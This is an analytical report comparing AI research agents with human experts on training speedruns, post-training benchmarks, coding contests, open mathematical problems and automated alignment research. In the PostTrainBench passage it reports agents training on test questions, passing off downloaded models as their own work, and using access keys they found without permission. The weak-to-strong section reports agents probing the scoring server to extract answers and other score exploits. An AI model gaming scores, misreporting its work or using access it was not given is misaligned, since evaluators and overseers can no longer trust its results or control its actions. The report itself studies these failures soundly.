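The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the ten main changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made, and judged seven good enough to merge. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, an opportunity GPT-5.5 found by timing each training step. One of the rejected changes froze part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which only helps in reaching that exact target.

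### When the model already knows the answers

METR had first started its agents from a much older record, the 12th, from November 2024, but set those results aside because of contamination. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one that a later record had introduced. GPT-5.5 mentioned no earlier solution but made changes very similar to those in three later records. A model can therefore use a remembered solution without mentioning it in its notes.

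When METR asked the models about records after the 78th, none of them knew any, so starting there removes direct contamination. The models may still know useful papers, but so do the human contestants. However, the 78th record already includes the improvements by Station and the other agents, so some of the gains that agents find most easily may already have been made.

Contamination matters more for benchmarks that start from older code. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next. The score is the share of the human gain that the agent recovers:

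(old record's time − agent's time) ÷ (old record's time − new record's time)

If people had cut training time from ten minutes to eight, an agent that cut it to nine would score 50%. Without hints, none of the four models tested recovered more than 20% on average. Those models are now far out of date, but a newer test had a similar result. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, in which agents worked offline for about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Contamination would tend to raise such scores, so it does not explain the low results.

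OpenAI also tests its models on a smaller version of the speedrun. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single H100 for less than a day. The public records are timed on eight H100s, so the training times are not directly comparable.

### Fewer steps instead of less time

The speedrun has a separate optimiser track, which is scored by the number of training steps the model needs to reach a loss of 3.28, so making the code run faster doesn't help. Contestants may change only the optimiser, its settings and the model's initial values. These rules make the track closer to ordinary research on training methods.

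Most entries start from Muon, an optimiser that came out of the speedrun's third record. At each step, training produces a proposed change G for every table of numbers in the model. A few directions usually dominate G, so the model learns slowly in the others. We can write G as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the size σ of the change in each direction. Muon makes all the sizes roughly equal to 1 by scaling G down and repeatedly applying a formula that has this effect on each size:

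σ → 2σ − 1.5σ³ + 0.5σ⁵

These coefficients come from the baseline code in Prime Intellect's experiments. With them, a size of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00, while a direction whose size is already near 1 hardly changes.

In May 2026 two agents beat the human record on this track. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 cut the number of training steps to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 to about 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The project took two weeks, about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, the chips would have cost about $42,000.

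Prime Intellect's staff were involved throughout, intervening about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but also to enforce the rules, move an agent off a method it was stuck on, or restart it. One restart affected the result. After Opus stopped working and the staff relaunched it, it downloaded a contestant's new variant of Muon, which later became part of its record-setting program. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

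In August, the company published a stricter follow-up experiment. It made 153 runs with 18 models, each on eight H200s with no internet access. The agents began at 3,290 steps, and the human record by then was 2,600. The last column shows how much of that 690-step gap each model closed.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 (8.7 days) | 82% |
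| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 (2.9 days) | 54% |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 (3.6 days) | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 (6.1 days) | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 (1.1 days) | 8% |

No model beat the human record, but Fable 5 may have come closer than the table shows. Prime Intellect used a stricter rule for accepting results than the speedrun does, and the baseline needed 40 more steps to pass it. If the human record also needed 40 more, Fable 5 would have closed about 87% of the gap between the baseline and the record. The smaller differences between models mean little, because two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs for each model and continued only the most promising, so the results are generally for the best of several runs.

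GPT-5.5's two results suggest that the May record owed much to other people's work. The model reached about 2,950 steps with access to human entries, occasional help from staff and two weeks of computing. Working offline and alone for about a day, it reached 3,234. The extra time and computing explain some of the difference, but Prime Intellect also concluded in May that the agents needed new human records to keep improving.

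The models in the August experiment mostly tried similar ideas, but the best ones tested them better. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 improved its result by 31 steps late in the experiment, after it had begun testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped together. These are real research skills, shown on a task with a fixed score. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was because of the models or the speedrun itself.

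### Whether the tricks work on larger models

These results matter to a company training a frontier model only if the improvements still help at a much larger scale. Muon did help at that scale, and developers of large models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, later adopted it.

Other improvements from the speedrun have also spread, though to a more closely related project. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that many recent improvements to nanochat, a project for training small chatbots cheaply, came from the speedrun's code. Karpathy could spend about three hours and $73 to train a model that outscored the original GPT-2, which cost roughly $43,000 to train in 2019. The speedrun's ideas account for only part of that saving, and a model at the level of GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

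Many of the other tricks probably won't transfer. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that the speedrun does not capture effects that depend on scale, and that some gains come from overfitting to the benchmark. A 1% gain in an 86-second run is less than a second, so removing a short fixed delay can set a record, but it would make almost no difference to a run that lasts for weeks. Bakouch says that people in the speedrun community often report that its methods fail at large scale, and suggests having agents test promising methods on bigger models as part of the search.

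This objection applies more to the agents' results than to the human ones. The speedrun's maintainer thought the agents' tuning would be "less useful for helping out on other models", whereas human contestants more often changed the design of the model or the system. Humans came up with Muon, and neither METR's runs nor Prime Intellect's produced anything comparable.

### Turning a trained model into an assistant

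The speedrun ends when a model can predict text. Developers then put the model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems and use software tools. *PostTrainBench (2026)* tests whether agents can do this work. An agent receives a small base model, which has had no post-training, and has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent gets no starter code or human help, and the overall score combines results for four base models on seven tests, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page.

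*PostTrainBench* compares the agents' results with the official versions of the same models, which their developers post-trained for public use. The official versions averaged 51.1%, while the best agent scored 23.2% in the March paper and 27.9% in the later conference version.

The official score differs from a usual human baseline because the developers' teams worked under different conditions from the agent. The teams were not limited to ten hours on one chip, which makes their score hard to match, and a human researcher with those limits might well fall short of it too. But the teams also had to make one model that was good at many things, while the agent can concentrate on a single test, so an agent that beats an official model may have done something the developer never tried to do.

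This helps explain why agents can win on individual tests while losing overall. *TrainExplorer (2026)*, published in November, gives newer results for Qwen3-4B, one of the base models.

| Test | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 |
| Health questions | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| Advanced science questions | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
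| School mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| Short programming problems | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 |
| Open-ended requests | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 |

The untrained base model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap to the official version in ten hours. Its model beat the official version at using software tools, where the base model had scored zero. It did worst, relative to the official version, on open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer to train towards. Opus 4.8 did much better on those requests but far worse on tools and programming, so neither agent was reliably good at post-training in general.

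Some agents trained on the test questions, or downloaded the official model and submitted it as their own work. Others came across access keys and used them without permission to generate training data. The organisers give a run the base model's score if they detect contamination or a substituted model. *To Train or To Game* objects that this corrects the score only afterwards, while the task still rewards whichever method scores highest. The penalty also depends on detection, and reworded test questions in a training set are harder to spot than a downloaded model.

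## Optimisation contests and open mathematical problems

In a live programming contest, an AI system competes against skilled, motivated people who work on the same problem under the same time limit. Open mathematical problems are a harder test because nobody has solved them, even without a time limit.

### Heuristic programming contests

The Japanese company AtCoder runs contests on optimisation problems so large that nobody can calculate the best answer. Each contest has one problem and lasts between four hours and two weeks. Contestants submit a program, AtCoder runs it on many inputs, and the best total score wins. About 1,000 people usually take part, and some of them solve similar problems for a living.

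Contest 058, held in December 2025, lasted four hours. Contestants spent 500 turns managing an imaginary apple business where some machines make apples and others make those machines. Sakana AI entered ALE-Agent, a harness that has language models write many programs in parallel, and it finished ahead of all 804 human contestants. It made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the attempt cost about $1,300.

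Sakana AI describes the win as proof that AI is capable of "original scientific discovery", but the expert comments it published support a more modest claim. ALE-Agent's program started with a reasonable plan and made random changes to it. It kept the changes that helped and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes kept one that hurt. Some of its changes rebuilt a large part of the plan at once, which the organisers hadn't expected. But Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, said the human runner-up's program also made very large changes.

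The win was also ALE-Agent's best result. Its rating across all its contests was equivalent to 66th place among active contestants.

AtCoder's annual world final is a harder test because only about a dozen of the best contestants qualify. The table includes an earlier ALE-Agent result from Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

| Contest | AI system | Result |
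|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contest, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st among about 1,000 people |
| World final, July 2025 | OpenAI | 2nd, behind one of 12 people |
| Contest 058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st, ahead of 804 people |
| World final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 1st, ahead of everyone |

In the 2025 final, OpenAI's model led for most of the ten hours but lost to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* puts his margin at about 9.5%. A year later, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, and OpenAI's system still won easily. It also won the other division, where the problems have exact answers, solving all five, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

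The AtCoder result is some of the best evidence that AI meets the top-expert standard, even though OpenAI sponsored the event (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*). The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* leave little room for luck, because AtCoder scores only a contestant's last working submission and uses inputs that it didn't use for the provisional ranking.

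The result doesn't show what people could do with more time. Dębiak guessed that they would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

### AlphaEvolve and record-breaking by search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses automatic search to look for new results in mathematics and computing. It repeats four steps.

1. A language model reads some earlier programs and their scores, and proposes a change to one of them.
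2. The system runs the changed program, which produces a candidate answer.
3. A fixed scoring program measures how good the answer is.
4. The system keeps the better programs as examples for later rounds.

One of its records is on a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in the 1950s. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size. Each number in the second group is then subtracted from each number in the first, and the goal is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give −2, −3, −1 and −2, so one difference occurs twice. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because they give −1, −2, 2 and 1, with no repeats.

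For very large n, mathematicians want to know how small the highest count can be as a share of n. Any method of splitting the numbers gives an upper limit on the answer, which a program can calculate and AlphaEvolve can try to lower. The best human limit was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924. In January 2026, TTT-Discover, the system that beat the human record in the TriMul kernel contest, lowered it again to 0.380876.

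Both systems beat the public record when their results appeared. But mathematicians had already proved that the answer is above 0.379, and the two improvements together closed less than 3% of the gap between that lower bound and the best upper bound found by humans. A result can therefore count as superhuman by the public-record standard even if the advance is very small.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth.

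### Hundreds of open problems at once

AlphaEvolve can improve an answer gradually because each small improvement raises its score. Most open problems require a proof, and a proof with a gap doesn't establish the result, so a model can't use a score to measure its progress.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, saying that there had been no progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. Willison reports that each cost under $2,000 in computing. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro,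 its most expensive way of running a model for the public.

Some of these results are among the most important in their fields. The model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving the problem exactly. It also proved that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory.

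Another result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing region at the strip's edges. The model ruled out all zeros above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that about six weeks later, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a solution to the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with the help of the company's AI.

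Not all of the results contain a striking new idea. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the zeta paper describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The Unique Games proof, however, departs much further from earlier work than anything in the AI-written kernels. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the Unique Games paper "horribly written" but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

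A mathematical record can also be useless in practice. The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, takes time proportional to n log n for n data points. The model reduced the log n part to roughly (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that cuts the time by less than one part in a trillion, before counting overhead. The result matters because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

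OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted a hypothesis that had guided computer science for 27 years. The hypothesis is a good example of a precisely stated question whose answer a machine can check.

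The hypothesis is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition mentions up to three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

Trying every combination of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, for which each extra variable multiplies the work by only about 1.3. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method can bring this factor below some fixed number c greater than 1, so the hardest problems always need at least cⁿ steps.

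Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a method that takes fewer than cⁿ steps for every c above 1, even 1.0001, once n is large enough. The method also counts how many choices of values work, which is a harder problem. It may not be faster on any problem small enough to run in practice, and it doesn't settle whether P equals NP.

An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October. It wrote 14 million tokens and had no human input while it worked. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The paper's web page lists human understanding of the text as "some parts".

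Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step, so nobody has to understand the whole proof to check it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this removes a "trust bottleneck", which exists because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement at the top of the file matches the question people meant to ask. Readers can easily check this for the zeta result because its statement is nine lines long, but other results can take more work. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than its announcement, and that Anthropic relied on AI models to confirm that its Lean proof matches its paper. Three unpaid academics recruited by OpenAI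 are running the only organised human review.

Two companies' models refuted the hypothesis in the same month, so the result was probably within reach of the best current models and not a lucky attempt. But neither model had to work out that the question was worth asking, because researchers had posed it in 1999 and spent decades showing how much depended on it.

### Success rate against best success

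According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made no publishable progress on roughly nine out of ten. The success rate is lower under stricter definitions. The table uses the percentages that Leech and colleagues gave in October.

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
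|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. If they used as much computing as successful ones, OpenAI used about 11 attempts, or 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, for each problem on which it made progress. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing for one result at $100 to $1,000. Including failures, the cost would be about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very cheap for a new result.

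These rates depend on the computing budget as well as the model. The zeta result, for instance, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues think it took far more than three hours.

Success rates also depend on who chooses the problems. OpenAI didn't say in August how many problems it had tried to get its ten solutions. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that it was about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried for its October release, though Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the release revealed nothing about the failure rate. His complaint that outsiders don't know the procedure is fairer, because only ten of the results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning.

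A low success rate is compatible with superhuman results because open problems are the ones that people have failed to solve. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, people have solved 900. A model that has never seen the answers can solve 800 of those 900, plus 30 of the 100 that are still open. People lead by 900 to 830 overall, but the model leads by 30 to 0 on the open problems. A test made up only of open problems can therefore show that a model has gone beyond everything people have published, but not where people are still better.

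Problems with unpublished human solutions can show where AI falls short of mathematicians. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten problems from their own research for a challenge called First Proof and kept their solutions secret. Scientific American reported that AI models' attempts highlighted their limitations. Those models are now well out of date, and the October results suggest that newer ones would do much better.

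Evaluators can make success rates comparable by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems on which each model gets four tries of up to a million tokens. Claude used 14 million tokens to find its 3-SAT method, 3.5 times the limit for all four tries combined, so a model could fail this test on a problem it would solve with a larger budget.

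"Superhuman" is therefore accurate for particular results, such as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but that doesn't mean the model will reliably solve the next problem. A company with thousands of stated problems and an easy way to check the answers can discard the failures and keep hundreds of new results. But a mathematician who needs one particular theorem would have about a 6% chance of getting a full solution at OpenAI's October rate.

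## Designing experiments when success has a fixed score

Unlike a stated problem in mathematics, a machine-learning problem usually requires experiments as well as argument. In several studies from 2026, people choose the problem and the scoring rule, and agents decide which experiments to run.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The best-known of these studies is the safety project that Anthropic cites in its June essay. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, first described it in April. The project concerns a future when AI systems are more capable than their human supervisors. People could then no longer mark every answer correctly, so a system would have to learn from flawed marking.

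The study uses a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a model eight times its size in place of the more capable system. The small model looks at pairs of chatbot replies and labels the one it thinks people would prefer. It makes many mistakes. The larger model trains on those labels, and the goal is for it to become much better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

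(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80% (invented figures). A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 23% of the gap between teacher and ceiling, and one at 79.4% has recovered 97%.

In the study's main comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%. Each agent had its own workspace and shared findings and code with the others. The agents proposed methods, chose and ran the experiments, and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score.

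Wen and colleagues give the human effort only in days, but at eight hours a day it comes to about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' 800. Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour, according to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), so the human week would have cost almost as much as the agents did.

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
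|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 7 days | 5 days |
| Total working time | about 112 hours (estimate) | 800 hours |
| Cost | about $16,800 in wages (estimate), plus computing | about $18,000, including computing |
| Job | Tune four published methods | Find any method that works |
| Share of gap recovered | 23% | 97% |

The difference in task matters more than the difference in hours. The people were setting a baseline from existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. One of the agents' simpler methods, which recovered 68%, trains the student on the half of the examples the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. One of the four methods the people tuned was closely related, since it trained only on the confident labels. Two researchers who spent their week looking for new methods might well have found something similar, so 23% is probably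 a poor estimate of what people could do.

Some of the agents' ideas were less obvious. One method keeps only the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the larger model already groups similar texts. It recovered 75%, and Wen and colleagues describe it as "alien". They also report that the agents succeeded in many directions where the researchers had expected them to fail.

### What people contributed

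In its June essay, Anthropic calls this an "open-ended research project" and writes that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played". But the team chose the problem because it has a single objective score, which is unusual in safety research. People also built the datasets, wrote working versions of the older methods and gave each agent a different starting point.

The starting points were vague. One agent's was to use tools for studying a model's internal workings, and another's was to weight some training examples more than others. Still, they made a large difference. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine agents without starting points soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. That puts them somewhat below 69%, compared with 97% for the agents that had starting points. The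 study had only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

More detailed guidance made the results worse. In early trials, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, and many sounded good but failed in practice. A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing also did badly. Agents without one tended to run a quick, small test of an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run, as a careful researcher would. The team made these observations during development and did not check them at full scale.

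### Gaming the score

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some used the server to extract correct answers. An agent would change its prediction for one example and submit again. If the score rose, the new prediction was right. These agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

In another exploit, agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the version that scored best and used it to train the next one. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, where the model had to judge whether programs worked, agents ran the programs to find out.

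None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected the cheating and disqualified those entries. Even so, the 97% partly reflects selection, because the agents used scores from the test data to decide what to try next.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

A better check is to apply a method to data that wasn't used to develop it. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the agents developed on chat replies and tried them on mathematics and coding, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, still about twice the human result. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. That method relied on the larger model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

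So the best method worked on more than one dataset. But when the team used Anthropic's own training system to apply one of the methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic's summary calls the method in that trial the agents' "most effective", but according to the original study, that method had recovered 78% of the gap. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the 97% method would do. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they failed to get useful first guesses from Sonnet 4, because they tried only the simplest way of asking.

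### A follow-up with 28 researchers

In August, Chen and colleagues published a larger study with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A team worked for up to 48 hours and typically tried 150 to 200 methods. A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved across several safety tests, and a method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

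The best methods achieved between 26% (flattery) and 96% (exploiting badly specified goals) of the possible improvement. They also helped on a test the agents never saw, for all ten behaviours, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study had, probably because the agents had to improve scores on several tests at once. When Chen's team let agents optimise for a single test, the gains did not carry over.

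For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven behaviours. Chen's team implemented and scored the ideas. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

The people could not test their ideas and improve the ones that failed, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 2 points, the top one would score about 5 points above the average by luck alone.

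The time the agents took to overtake the best human idea is more informative. On four of the behaviours, at least one human idea passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. The agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea on these behaviours, and 14.5 hours on the slowest. A team that spread 150 methods evenly over 48 hours would have tried about 27 in 8.6 hours. So the best of three to seven untested human ideas was better than roughly the first two dozen that the agents had tested. The people seem to have made better first guesses, and the agents overtook them because they could keep trying new methods.

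But when Chen's team compared 30 searches that began from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, the two groups did about equally well. This seems to contradict the April finding that starting points matter, but the two results may be compatible, because the April study gave agents vague directions and the August study gave them specific proposals. The August agents also began with a shared survey of the research literature, which may have served the same purpose as a human idea.

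Scoring exploits were less of a problem this time. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

In the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 also spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Training on its best data closed 65% of the early version's gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covers ten kinds of behaviour, while Anthropic's own training has to cover much more.

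### A test with no feedback from the scorer

An agent cannot use its score to improve its work if it learns the score only at the end. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs gene therapies, built a test of this kind for hiring. Participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a laboratory measurement, but are not told what was measured. They have to predict the measurements for other sequences and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. Dyno has never published the data, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

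Since 2018, 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning have taken the test. They were told to spend at most two to three hours on it, and short time limits tend to favour models. Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use and a GPU, and ran it eight times.

| | Prediction | Design |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | How well the predicted ranking matches the true one | The true value of the best new sequence |
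| Claude Mythos 5.1's average | Above the 90th percentile of people | Above the 75th percentile of people |

One of the eight runs also beat the top person at prediction. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" on such tasks. This slightly overstates the result, because the model's average did not pass the best of the 57. By the standards at the start of this report, the model clearly beats the typical expert.

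The model submitted once per run and learned nothing from the scorer, so repeated submissions cannot explain this result. It had to decide how to test its predictions on the data it had, and when to trust them. The result is good evidence of skill at analysing data, but the test covers only part of experiment design because participants cannot choose what to measure next.

In a variant of the test, Anthropic gave the models eight scored reports from an earlier model's attempts and up to 24 hours. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had without the reports. Older models also improved on most measures, but improved little or not at all at predicting the full set of sequences. Learning from earlier results is a large part of choosing good experiments, so this is a useful sign, but no person has taken the test under the same conditions.

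### The best attempt and the average attempt

Published research is a tougher human baseline than a few hours of work. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five well-regarded machine-learning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent received the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison in the paper, and had to invent a better method.

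The table covers three runs per task by an agent using GPT-5. A score of 1 matches the published method. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, shows the score of the best older method, which the agent already had.

| Task | Agent's average | Agent's best of 3 | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn new image categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Split materials-science text into useful units | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
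| Match images with captions | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Explain predictions about time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Reuse past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.83 |

In the middle column, the agent appears close to human researchers on three of the five tasks, but on two of those three, even its best result was worse than the code it started with. Only one run in 15 improved on the older methods. That run beat the published method on one of the task's two measures but fell below the best older method on the other, so the 1.07 is less impressive than it looks.

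A company with a reliable score can keep its best run. Without that score, it can't tell which run to keep, so the average run is a better guide to what it will get.

The agents struggled to carry out ideas as well as to come up with good ones. When Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the published method, it still failed to beat the older methods. On the reinforcement-learning task, it understood the idea and planned a sensible implementation, but the part meant to generate training data never produced any. In another run, a Claude agent spent hours checking a log file that had stopped changing. It concluded that the output was delayed, but the training had crashed.

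These agents used GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in August, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It compared six agents, with and without access to a folder of relevant papers, against the best published human result on each of six tasks, 72 combinations in all. Each agent had 24 hours on one older GPU and could submit up to ten solutions.

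In ten of the 72, the agent's best solution matched or beat the human record. Eight of the ten were on labelling the emotions in online comments, and the other two were on identifying bird species and forecasting weather data. No agent reached the record on the remaining three tasks. On one of these, forecasting electrical transformer data, the best agent's error was 35% higher than the best human method's.

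The agents worked under a much tighter computing limit than many of the researchers whose records they tried to beat, so ten out of 72 is a respectable result. But it counts the best of ten attempts, and some winning margins were small. On the emotion task, the human record was 0.552, and the agents that beat it scored between 0.555 and 0.564.

To assess how original the agents' solutions were, Yang's group split each one into standard parts, such as how it processes the data and what model it uses, and compared these with the parts of 327 human entries. About 45% of the agents' solutions matched an existing human method in every part, and another 28% differed in only one. All ten record-matching combinations used an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models and is a standard way to gain a little accuracy.

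Human researchers also recombine known parts, so this does not show that the agents are bad at design. The agents' research habits are a stronger reason for doubt. Given ten chances, an agent typically tried only three or four distinct designs. Five of the six agents could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods on their task in only two of 60 agent-task combinations. When agents had a folder of papers, they opened about 5% of the papers.

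### Good design or many cheap experiments

The agents in these studies read results, repair broken code and drop ideas that fail, so they clearly do more than guess at random. It is less clear how much of their success comes from choosing good experiments and how much from running a lot of them. Anthropic itself suggests that agents might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise require good research taste.

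In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether trying more kinds of ideas is enough to make agents do better. They compared six search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks. Every strategy used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing and running code, so only the way of choosing the next experiment differed. Each run had 100 experiments, and a hidden test decided the final score.

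The simplest strategy, greedy search, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves. Its average improvement was 0.192, compared with 0.193 for a complicated strategy that keeps many versions of the program and can return to earlier ones. Greedy search did well when many small changes helped but got stuck when few did. A strategy that started with greedy search and widened its search after progress stopped did better than both.

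Zou and colleagues then found that successful runs improved early, moved far from the starting code and kept going in a consistent direction. Success had no significant link with the variety of solutions, the amount of text the model generated or the running time. Chen's group also found in the August study that variety was not associated with higher scores.

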